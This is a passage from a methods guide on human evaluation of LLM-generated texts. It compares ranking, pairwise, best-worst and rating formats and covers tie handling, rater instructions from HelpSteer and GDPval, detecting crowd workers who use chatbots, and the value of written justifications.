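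Long texts create a layout problem for any format. In the study by Popp and colleagues, scrolling bothered people even though they were judging short workplace answers on a laptop connected to a 55-inch screen. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, reports that participants in that study who compared pairs or rated single texts had to scroll up and down to consult the material for each question, and that 70% of those interviewed mentioned it. The best-worst pages were shorter because all the questions were in one table.

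Mertsiotaki and colleagues then redesigned the rating page. The source and the generated text stayed visible side by side while the questions scrolled, and the page was half as long. Five new participants chose the middle grade 33 times, while the five who had used the old page chose it 59 times. The new participants also took 16 minutes longer, partly because they wrote more comments. The groups are too small to show that the ratings became more accurate, but nobody complained about reading or finding the texts any more.

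A 2,000-word card is difficult to drag past another of the same length. For texts of a page or more, it therefore makes sense to drag only labels, such as A to D, and keep the full texts in fixed panes next to the list.

### What pairs reveal and what they cost

Pairwise comparison is the easiest choice to explain. The rater keeps two texts in mind instead of four or thirteen, and both can fit on one screen. Pairs also show when a rater is inconsistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a *cycle*, which no ranked list can represent. A cycle violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, should like A at least as much as C (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*).

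A list ranking can't contain a cycle. The rater has to put one of the three texts first, so the data will look consistent whether the rater was sure or guessing.

Counting cycles is an easy way to check whether raters are paying attention. Three texts make three pairs and eight possible combinations of answers, two of which are cycles, so a rater who picks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Four texts make six pairs and 64 combinations, of which only 24 fit a consistent order, so random answers will contain at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. A rater who produces cycles at close to these rates is either guessing or sees almost no difference between the texts.

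Careful raters can also produce cycles, especially when the question covers several qualities. In this invented example, three texts have the following places on three criteria:

| Text | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A rater who always prefers the text that is better on two of three criteria can produce a cycle while applying that rule consistently. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. The rater will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking about each criterion separately removes this cause, so cycles on a single criterion are better evidence of carelessness than cycles on overall quality.

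The main drawback of pairwise comparison is repetition. In the experiment by Popp and colleagues, five people compared eight texts in all 28 possible pairs. Three of the five called the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed because they kept seeing the same texts. Skimming undermines the format's main advantage, that raters look closely at two texts at a time.

### Ties and the size of the difference

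Allowing ties changes what each format can record. Four texts have 24 possible orders without ties and 75 with them. If ties are forbidden, a rater who sees no difference has to invent one. Over many raters, these invented preferences should roughly cancel out, unless something such as screen position biases them in one direction. With only one rater per set, they don't cancel out, and researchers can't tell an arbitrary choice from a firm preference.

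Permitting ties also has drawbacks, because raters may use them to avoid difficult decisions and some analyses discard them. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in the rating interface, then dropped them when training the reward model. This does little harm in training, because a tie doesn't show the model which text to prefer. When comparing systems, however, dropping ties can make a small advantage look large. If system A wins 20 comparisons, system B wins 10 and 70 are ties, A wins two thirds of the decided comparisons but only a fifth of the total.

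Ties also work differently in lists and pairs. A rater may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still see that A is better than C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Pairwise comparisons can record all three judgments. In a list, if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must also tie with C, so the rater has to drop one of the judgments.

A rule for when to use a tie helps raters. Under the InstructGPT instructions, when two texts were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. They were to call it a tie only if the task didn't make clear which one that was.

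Some formats also record how large a difference is. RankME does so with numbers, and Whitfill and Slocum with sums of money. *A comparison of a traditional ranking format to a drag-and-drop format* (2013), a psychology thesis, tested a simpler version in which people dragged items into bins on a screen. They could show a tie by putting two items in the same bin, and could also indicate the distance between ranks. Another method is to ask, after a choice, whether the winner is slightly, clearly or much better. A rater who has just compared two texts can answer this without rereading them.

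### Best-worst choices against ratings

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested such a question as part of a larger comparison in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They had four models summarize the same 200 news articles, 100 from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Crowd workers then judged how factually consistent the summaries were with the articles. Some rated each summary on a five-point or ten-point scale. Others picked the most and least consistent of an article's four summaries, and in one version they also scored the gap between those two from 1 to 3.

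The table shows two measures of reliability. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when workers agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the split-half figure, the researchers divided the workers into two groups and correlated the two groups' scores for the four models.

| Format | CNN/DailyMail, agreement | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, agreement | XSum, split-half |
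|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap score | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst choices were far more reliable than five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail, but the two were about equally reliable on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the summaries. Many of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were accurate, so workers gave them a 4 or a 5, and the models' averages all fell between 3.86 and 4.02. Workers making a best-worst choice had to look for differences that they could ignore when rating. On XSum, one model averaged 2.79 and the other three about 3.3 or 3.4, a gap large enough to show up in any format.

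The split-half correlations rest on only four models, so one unusual model can change them substantially. The agreement figures use individual summaries and are more trustworthy. Agreement was higher for best-worst choices than for five-point ratings on both collections, though only slightly on XSum. The gap score improved agreement on both, nearly doubling it on CNN/DailyMail, and required one extra click per set.

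Ratings were also unstable over time. When 43 workers rated the same summaries again a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points, several times the gap between the best and worst models on CNN/DailyMail.

The better format may depend on the criterion. Steen and Markert, cited by Tang and colleagues, found ranking more reliable than ratings for the coherence of summaries but less reliable for repetition. A plausible reason is that raters can count repeated phrases in a single text, while coherence is easier to judge against another text.

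Best-worst choices also work for collections far too large to rank. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) describes a design for 1,000 historical texts, which would make 499,500 pairs. The researchers divided them into 2,000 overlapping sets of four, so that each text appeared in eight sets, and calculated a score for each text:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

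The score runs from −1 to 1. Language models made most of the choices in that study, but the formula is the same for people. In the earlier example with answers A to D, two of the three raters put A first for accuracy, one put B first, and all three put D last, so the scores would be 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. C gets 0 because nobody chose it as best or worst, but a text that half of the raters chose as best and the other half as worst would also get 0.

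### Four formats on the same eight texts

Popp and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison. They assigned five of their 20 participants to each of four formats, and all 20 judged a good and a bad answer from each model (GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and Luminous). They also used interviews and written comments to supplement the formats, but none of the six methods was a list ranking.

| Format | What each person did | Mean time |
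|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 8 texts on 10 criteria, 80 ratings | 26 minutes |
| Yes, no or don't know | 8 texts on 10 criteria, 80 answers | 33 minutes |
| Best-worst choice | 28 pages of 4 texts, 14 for each of 2 criteria | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | 28 pairs on 10 criteria, 280 choices | 61 minutes |

Pairwise comparison took longest overall, but it covered five times as many criteria as the best-worst format. It took about 6 minutes per criterion, compared with 19 for best-worst choices. This difference is due more to the study design than to the format, because each text appeared seven times on average for each best-worst criterion, and each page covered only one criterion. People who made best-worst choices complained less about repetition than those who compared pairs, but more about how hard it was to decide which text was best or worst.

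The yes-or-no questions took longer to answer than the five-point ratings, and two of the five people who answered them wanted an option like "partly true". A simpler scale doesn't always make decisions quicker, because raters have to force borderline cases into one of the categories.

GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last overall in all four formats. Llama 2 came second in every format except pairwise comparison, where Luminous did. With four models and five people per format, this difference could easily be due to chance.

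Popp and colleagues recommend ratings as the most efficient format. They calculated that a full study of the eight texts would need 13 people and cost 69 euros with ratings, but would need 153 to 187 people and cost more than 1,000 euros with any other format. These estimates depend on the size of the differences that each group of five people happened to find, so they are far less certain than the times in the table. They also report that all four formats agreed with a computer measure of similarity to a reference answer, but they had used the same measure to select the bad answers, so some of the agreement was a result of that selection.

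### The case against averaging ratings

Ratings may be quick and popular with raters, but most studies average them and rank the systems by their averages. The strongest objection to ratings is Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument that this can give the wrong winner even when every rater is honest and careful.

The grades on a rating scale have an order but no fixed distance between them. A rater may think the step from 1 to 2 is much larger than the step from 4 to 5, but averaging the grades assumes the steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales made this assumption and only one justified it.

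Even with equal steps, a scale with few grades can still mislead because it rounds opinions. Suppose a rater's real opinion is a number from 0 to 5, which the rater rounds up to a whole grade. Model X writes two stories worth 3.0 each, which both get a 3. Model Y writes one worth 2.1, which gets a 3, and one worth 3.1, which gets a 4. X is better by 0.4 on average, but Y's average rating is 0.5 higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference like this only if the true averages are less than one grade apart. Many real comparisons fall within that range, since a new system is often only a little better than the old one.

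Raters also use different parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may only give scores between 0 and 10, and another only between 90 and 100. To combine their scores properly, everyone would have to agree on what the best and worst possible texts look like and score them the same. This is feasible for translation, where researchers can show a correct and an incorrect version, but not for stories, which can be excellent in many different ways.

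Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also see problems with rankings and pairwise comparisons. Like Whitfill and Slocum, they object to counting wins, and they add that researchers can't average rankings as if they measured how good a text is. They propose showing raters a fixed number of texts from two systems and asking how likely they would be to prefer one system to the other. In a test with stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, this method reproduced all five differences that they had expected from earlier research, while averaged five-point ratings reproduced two. The comparison depends on those expectations being right, for instance that each larger model wrote better stories. The method also doesn't evaluate individual texts, so it can't supply training data or show which texts were poor.

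In a study that ranks texts within sets, researchers can avoid much of the problem more simply by using ratings only to order the texts. If a rater gives four texts a 5, 4, 4 and 2, the researcher can record the first as best, the next two as tied and the last as worst. It then doesn't matter whether that rater is strict or generous. The two texts rated 4 may still differ in quality because ratings are rounded, but a short ranking step afterwards can separate them.

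### Pairs and ratings from the same experts

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same works, so differences between people can't explain the result. The works were 150 Chinese paintings rather than texts. For each of three types of painting, five experts judged 50 works on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

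The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from pairwise comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher with pairwise comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion, and the gap tended to be larger on subjective criteria such as artistic conception.

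However, the pairwise rankings took the experts far more work. Each expert made 3,060 pairwise judgments and 250 ratings, for totals of 45,900 and 3,750. A five-grade scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings tied, while hundreds of comparisons can separate nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues report that pairwise comparison kept its advantage when they equalized the number of judgments, which answers part of this objection.

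The larger difficulty is applying the result to texts. An expert can take in two paintings at a glance and look at them again in seconds, but nobody could read two research proposals 3,060 times. Two text studies that Zhao and colleagues cite support parts of their finding. Song and colleagues found that people agreed more when they judged machine translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. Bansal and colleagues found that the same people's ratings and rankings conflicted on a substantial share of items, so the choice of format can change the result.

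In the painting study, the researchers could order works of one type from pairwise comparisons alone, but they had no common scale for comparing a landscape with a portrait. For fixed points, they used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and they fitted the pairwise results around them. A text study can do the same on a small scale by asking for ratings as well as an order. The ratings then link sets that have no texts in common, such as answers to different prompts.

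### Matching the format to the texts

A large set of texts can be split into smaller, overlapping sets shown on separate screens. Nine texts can be arranged in twelve sets of three so that every pair appears together exactly once. Thirteen texts can be arranged in the same way in thirteen sets of four, with each text appearing in four sets. If different raters take different sets, nobody has to rank thirteen texts at once, and the study still covers all 78 pairs. This quadruples the total reading and makes the result depend more on differences between raters, so several people should judge each set.

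The table below gives a starting point based on the number and length of the texts. Its limits are judgments based on the studies above, not measured thresholds. A pilot with a few sets will show whether raters can manage the workload.

| Texts per prompt | Short texts (a few sentences) | Long texts (a page or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pairwise choice with a tie option and a question about the size of the difference | The same, with both texts in fixed panes |
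| 3 to 5 | Drag-and-drop list for each criterion, with ties | Rating after each text, then a list of labels to drag into order, with ties |
| 6 to 9 | Rating of each text followed by a list, or best-worst choices in overlapping sets of four | Overlapping sets of three or four, divided among raters |
| 10 to 20 | Best-worst choices in overlapping sets of four; one long list only if the top places are all that matters | Overlapping sets of three or four, with fewer systems if the reading takes too long |
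| Hundreds | Best-worst choices in overlapping sets of four | Ratings, with pairwise choices between texts that score about the same |

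## Instructing raters and collecting written justifications

In any format, raters soon meet cases that a one-line question doesn't cover. They may have to compare an answer that gets the main point right but two details wrong with one that gets only the details right, or judge answers on a subject they have never studied. If the instructions don't address such cases, each rater makes up a rule, and the results mix disagreement about the texts with disagreement about the rules.

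Nvidia has published two sets of detailed guidelines for comparing pairs of chatbot answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) used the earlier set to collect judgments on about 9,000 pairs for training reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) revised the guidelines and collected judgments on over 40,000 more pairs. In both projects, raters also wrote a short justification for each choice.

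### What instructions have to settle

Raters need to know what order to read in. Both Nvidia projects had them score each answer separately before choosing between the two, as the InstructGPT raters did. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they also explained each helpfulness score without mentioning the other answer. Raters ranking a list can do the equivalent by reading every text once before moving any. When they rank for accuracy, it makes sense for them to read the source material first, so that they don't judge the rest against the first text.

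Instructions should also specify whether raters should look facts up. If only some raters check dates, those who go by memory are ranking the texts by plausibility instead of truth. The 2024 guidelines told raters to search the internet when unsure. The 2025 guidelines allowed a search engine and freely accessible pages but banned AI tools. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a study with such a ban should specify whether raters may rely on these summaries.

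Some facts also change over time. The 2025 guidelines set July 2024 as the cut-off. Their example is an answer that lists Spain's European football titles but omits the one it won that month. Raters had to mark such an answer as outdated and lower its correctness score, unless the answer gave the date of its information.

The 2024 guidelines rank faults by type, with failures to follow the prompt's instructions first, then problems with correctness, formatting and clarity. A study with separate criteria doesn't need this order, but it does need a rule for weighing faults within a criterion. Under the 2025 guidelines, raters judge errors by their overall impact rather than their number. In the guidelines' example, the question is who won Euro 2024. An answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names the wrong team and gets the rest right.

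Neither project allowed raters to call a tie, although they could mark both answers as invalid. Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look for small differences instead of defaulting to a neutral rating. Even so, in 22% of the 2024 pairs, raters disagreed in ways that averaged out to no preference. Raters who saw no difference were also told to slightly prefer the shorter answer. This rule builds a preference for short texts into the data that nobody can later separate from the raters' own taste. A ranking study can avoid this by allowing a tie only when a rater has looked for a difference and found none that would matter to a reader.

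Finally, raters need to be able to skip texts they don't know enough to judge. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they flagged and skipped tasks that needed programming skills or a language outside their group's expertise. Skipping is better than guessing, but it removes the hardest subjects first. Researchers should record which sets raters skip and pass them to someone qualified, or the results will describe only the easier prompts.

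### A model instruction for accuracy

The invented instruction below applies these rules to one criterion. In this example, raters are given four answers based on a source document and drag the answers' labels into order.

1. Read the question and the source document. Then read all four answers once before you move any label.
2. Rank the answers by how well their claims agree with the source. Ignore style, length and missing facts, which other parts of the study cover.
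3. If the source doesn't settle a claim, search the web for up to five minutes. Don't use a chatbot or rely on AI summaries in the search results.
4. Judge errors by how badly they would mislead a reader. One wrong dose is worse than three misspelled names.
5. Give two answers the same place only if you would trust them equally after checking.
6. If you still can't judge the subject, press "Skip". We pay for skipped sets too.
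7. In one or two sentences, quote the claim that did most to decide your order and explain what is right or wrong about it.

Paying raters for the sets they skip gives them one less reason to guess, but researchers then have to watch for raters who skip everything. Rule 7 calls for a specific claim so that someone else can check it.

Two or three worked examples should follow the rules, including a close case. Raters may learn more from the examples than from the rules, so the examples must match the rules. In the 2024 guidelines, "better" (as opposed to "slightly better") is for answers that are clearly better. Yet the sample justification for that grade, which compares two short paragraphs on renewable energy, reads "One could consider @Response 1 the better response". A rater who copies this example will use the grade for much smaller differences than the rule allows.

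### Experts or crowd workers

Expertise matters most when raters judge accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers agreed less with the study's other human annotators than those annotators did with one another. These workers labeled texts rather than ranking them, and low agreement alone doesn't prove they were wrong, but the result gives little reason to expect crowd workers to replace trained readers.

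For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the vendors that supplied the raters assigned them by expertise. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in any other language they rated. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

When a text is for the general public, ordinary readers are better judges of its clarity than experts, because a specialist can follow a badly explained paragraph by already knowing what it should mean. Splitting the criteria between the two groups also saves money, since experts then rate only the criteria that require their expertise.

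Different groups of raters may use the same rating options differently. In the general, science and code parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one answer was most often rated "better" than the other. In the multilingual part, most preferences were slight or averaged out to none. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, since Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three parts and a company called Translated supplied those for the fourth, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also supplied the 2024 raters, whose preferences clustered around zero like those in the multilingual part, and the code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. Researchers who use several groups should give them some of the same texts, so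 that they can distinguish differences between groups from differences between texts.

### How GDPval used experts

For *GDPval*, which used experts to judge long texts, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years in the occupation whose work they would judge, and accepted about 10% of applicants. Candidates had a résumé check and an AI-assisted interview, and graders also completed a questionnaire about their occupation. Those accepted had to finish a training course and pass a quiz. Experts who created the tasks also attended live calls on grading standards and common errors. OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour, including for training.

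In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders received the original request for each task, any reference files, and two or more pieces of finished work with no label showing who or what had produced them. They ranked the pieces and wrote a detailed justification. They also classed each AI-made piece as better than, as good as or worse than the human one.

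Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, about a quarter of the time a professional would need to do the task itself. At the lowest rate of pay, 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each cost more than $79,000. Having the same expert judge several outputs for one task saves some reading, but the expert's impression of one output can affect their judgment of the next.

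OpenAI staff monitored how long graders took, and reviewers flagged work that looked careless. The experts chose how many tasks to do in one session, and the order of the tasks was not random. A study with fewer staff could at least randomize the order so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same tasks.

Next, the researchers read justifications by hand and found that most complaints concerned instructions, facts or formatting. They then had a language model sort all the justifications into these groups and into narrower types of fault. Adding up the narrower types gives the following shares of all comparisons:

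| Fault the expert named | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

Experts complained far more often that a text left out something the client had asked for than that it got a fact wrong. A study with criteria only for accuracy and clarity would have missed this, the main reason models lost. But the table leaves most losses unexplained. Claude's work lost to the human version in about 52% of comparisons, and the faults in its column add up to less than 15%. In the other cases, the expert may have preferred the human version without naming a fault in Claude's, or given a reason too vague to classify.

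The explanation for GPT-5's losses also changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2025 version, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, but in the revised version, failures to follow instructions are nearly twice as common as formatting faults. Claude's overall score is 47.6% in both versions, so the change probably comes from how the model sorted the justifications and not from new gradings. A study that sorts reasons automatically should also have people sort a sample and report how often they agree with the program.

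OpenAI has said that future versions of *GDPval* will include more interactive work. The 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues still uses the 220 public tasks and written justifications. In its newer results, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons with professionals. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a separate leaderboard that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built on the same tasks. This leaderboard scores models mainly against one another.

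### Training, pilots and revision

A qualification round tests whether candidates can do the task before they see the real data. For the original HelpSteer dataset, Nvidia required a training course and practice assignments, and only people who passed could join. Practice sets work best when researchers can defend the correct answers, for example when one text contains a planted wrong date. If candidates have to match the researchers' preferences on style, the study selects people who share the researchers' taste, which inflates the agreement it reports.

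A pilot tests the instructions rather than the raters. Two or three raters judge the same five to ten sets, and the researchers read their justifications wherever the rankings differ. If one rater penalized a missing fact under accuracy and another didn't, the instructions need to say whether missing facts count against accuracy. If one rater missed an error that another found, the cause is more likely time, attention or knowledge. If both understood the question and noticed the same things but weighed them differently, the disagreement is probably real, and rewriting the instructions to remove it would hide a result. If the instructions change in a way that affects the rankings, the pilot rankings should be left out of the final data.

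The pilot should use the same kind of raters as the main study. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) piloted their survey on AI use with 88 student volunteers, telling some to use a chatbot and others not to. The students behaved differently from paid online workers, who often browsed other websites during the survey. The pilot was still useful because chatbot users answered an attention question in a recognizable way, so Xu and Malkin added another attention question.

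### Planted checks, pay and time

Planted checks are items with a known right answer, hidden among the real ones. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each batch of 30 social media posts contained three that told participants which label to choose. The researchers excluded the work of anyone who failed two of the three.

An attention-check instruction catches raters who aren't reading, but a chatbot can follow it too, and it doesn't test whether a rater can do the task. For an accuracy ranking, a better check is to include two versions of the same text in a set, one with several facts changed. The changed version should rank lower. The changes have to be easy to confirm from the source, or careful raters will fail as well.

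A rater who orders the texts at random will pass this check half the time, so one or two checks are not enough. With three checks, half of all guessers would still get through if the study excluded only those who failed at least two. With ten, only about 5% would get through if it excluded anyone who failed three or more. A long study has room for ten checks, but in a study with a dozen sets, it may be more practical to screen raters carefully beforehand and read their justifications.

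Completion time is another check. Nobody can read four long research proposals in five minutes, so a ranking submitted that quickly shouldn't count. The minimum time should be well below a normal reading time, because some people read fast and raters don't need to read all of a hopeless text.

Pay also affects speed. If a study pays a fixed sum per set, a rater who skims and finishes in half the time doubles their hourly income. Koo and colleagues' workers earned roughly $11 an hour at their average pace, and could have earned more by reading less. Hourly pay removes this incentive but rewards slow work, so it also needs some monitoring. A reasonable compromise for online studies is to pay a fixed sum based on how long careful pilot raters took, and to require a minimum time.

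### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can paste four texts into a chatbot, ask for a ranking and copy the result. This is especially harmful in a study that checks an automatic judge, because the researchers may end up comparing one language model with another and reporting the result as agreement with people.

The best evidence on how often workers submit AI-assisted responses comes from their own chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to 1% of submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding those workers lowered the rate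 to 0.4%.

The true rate of AI use could be higher, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly. Workers may use AI more for ranking long texts than in the average study, because assistance was more common in submissions that took longer and paid more. AI use also extended beyond writing, since about half of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, a category that would include rankings.

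The choice of recruitment site may matter more than any safeguard. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, which many older ranking studies used. They found signs that a chatbot had written the open answers in fewer than 10% of Prolific responses and more than 80% of Mechanical Turk responses. They had no proof of AI use in individual cases, but detection errors could hardly explain such a large gap.

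Most researchers expect the problem but don't have a reliable remedy. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they thought came from a language model. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Judgments of style are subjective, and checking for fast work will probably miss many cases, because Sehgal and colleagues found that assisted submissions tended to take longer. Unusually fast work is still a reason for exclusion, whether or not a model was used.

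Researchers can easily add a ban on AI use to the instructions. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no signs of AI use among 50 people whom they had asked to avoid it, but use was already so low there that this could be chance. A ban without checks does little to prevent AI use. In the chat histories, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions for which workers had used ChatGPT despite explicit instructions not to, and researchers had paid for all of them.

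Recording what raters copy is better than blocking copy and paste. Blocking lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, and in a ranking study it would also stop raters from quoting the texts in their justifications. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged participants who selected and copied a post. For rankings, copying is better evidence of chatbot use than pasting, because a rater who gets an order from a chatbot can enter it by dragging the labels, without pasting anything. The length of the copied text matters too, since a rater who copies a name or a date is probably checking a fact, as instructed, while one who copies all four answers probably isn't.

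A few people account for most of the assistance, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers across studies as well as answer by answer. A small study can do something similar by recruiting a modest group, reviewing each person's work as a whole and inviting the careful raters back.

### What justifications are for

Researchers ask raters to justify their choices in writing for four reasons. Having to explain a choice may make raters slow down and look again. Written justifications also let someone else check the raters' judgments, and they can reveal a quality that the criteria don't cover, as *GDPval*'s did with missing deliverables. Developers can also use them to train models.

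Written justifications are most clearly useful for checking ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 7.6% of justifications never named the better answer. Some said the two answers were equal, but the form had no option for a tie, so the scores recorded a preference the rater didn't have. This was clear only from the text. A justification can also show that a rater misread the question or relied on false information, and a researcher can then correct the instructions or return the set.

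The case for training models on written justifications is weaker, because verdicts have so far been more useful. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a model to write a justification and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, the version with justifications scored 88.1 and the one without scored 90.0. Justifications raised scores slightly on difficult chat questions (82.2 against 80.0) but lowered them on mathematics and coding (84.9 against 90.9). Reward models trained on the strength of the preference did better than either version, scoring up to 94.1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* instead let a model write its own reasoning and rewarded it for matching people's scores and preferences.

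### Free length or two sentences

The two Nvidia projects differ most in how they asked raters for reasons. In 2024, raters got a text box and very little guidance, and wrote 483 characters on average, or nearly 100 words. In 2025, raters had to explain their preference in one or two sentences totaling 10 to 50 words. The guidelines banned vague statements, lists and first-person phrases. These justifications averaged 215 characters.

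To see what raters wrote about, the 2025 paper counted justifications that contained words linked to each quality, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness.

| Quality | Free length (2024) | One or two sentences (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length and detail | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

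The 2024 paper had used the same list of words but reported much lower figures for its own data, including 12.9% for correctness. A language model that sorted the same justifications put that share at 61.4%, which makes the later count more believable. The later count also treats both datasets alike.

The column totals give an average of 2.4 qualities per justification at free length and 1.6 in the short form. The free-length texts were more than twice as long but covered only about 1.5 times as many qualities, so the short form seems to lose less than its length suggests. This is despite a compulsory opening, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which took up to 48 of its 215 characters. The projects also used different prompts, models and raters, so length may not explain the whole difference.

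The shorter length matters in a study with several criteria. A rater who judges 50 sets on five criteria and explains every ranking would write around 25,000 words at the 2024 length. At the 2025 length, the total would be about 11,000 words, which is still too much for most people. A more realistic plan is to ask for a short reason on the most important criterion in every set and on the other criteria in a random fifth of the sets. Raters shouldn't know in advance which rankings they will have to explain.

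One or two sentences can't explain a full ranking of four texts, so the instructions should specify which part to explain, such as why the first text ranked above the second or why the last text ranked last. Otherwise, raters will tend to describe whichever difference is easiest to explain, usually the one between the best and worst texts.

### Whether the reasons show what swayed the rater

Wang and colleagues also used the 2024 justifications to test whether their guidelines had worked. They had a language model check each justification for 24 features that earlier research had linked to people's preferences. Features close to the project's own criteria, such as being informative or relevant, came up in 90.1% of justifications, while stylistic ones, such as being friendly or engaging, came up in 5.9%. They wrote that this "suggests the effectiveness of our guidance" to focus on substance.

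The paper's grouping makes the contrast look larger than it is. The 90.1% includes "well written" (38.0% of justifications), "concise" (19.7%) and "structured" (13.5%), which most readers would call matters of style. "Truthful" came up in only 16.0%. The paper counts mainly tone as style, so its figures show only that raters seldom mentioned tone. One of the sample justifications in the guidelines gives "style and formatting" as the main reason for preferring an answer about photosynthesis.

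The guidelines also influenced which reasons raters thought worth writing down. A rater who has just read guidelines that list correctness and clarity but not tone is unlikely to write that they chose an answer because it was friendly. The 2025 data contain a hint of this effect. Raters of code, who had extra instructions to check for code comments and good coding style, mentioned length and detail in 38.0% of justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The researchers attribute this difference to the instructions, which may have changed the raters' choices, their explanations or both. The study would have needed a group of raters without the guidelines to find out which.

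People often don't know why they prefer something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had played a part when the researchers suggested it. They were probably sincere, and gave the kind of reason that usually explains why someone likes a pair of stockings.

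Raters of texts are in much the same situation. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If the order did sway some raters, their justifications would not reveal it, because raters don't cite an answer's position as a reason for preferring it. Length or a confident tone could also sway raters unnoticed, since a rater may experience them as thoroughness or expertise and call the answer "informative".

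The 90.1% is good evidence that raters understood which reasons the project considered legitimate, but weak evidence of why they made their choices. Reasons are more trustworthy when raters cite something others can check, such as a wrong date or a missing section, though even a real error may not have decided the choice.

Changing the text is a stronger test of whether a fault affects raters' choices than asking them about it. OpenAI did something close to this after finding that GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting errors. It prompted the model to inspect its files before submitting them. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. This suggests that at least some of the faults they had complained about affected their choices. But in the same prompt OpenAI also told the model to check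 for errors and be less wordy, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

### Reasons before or after the choice

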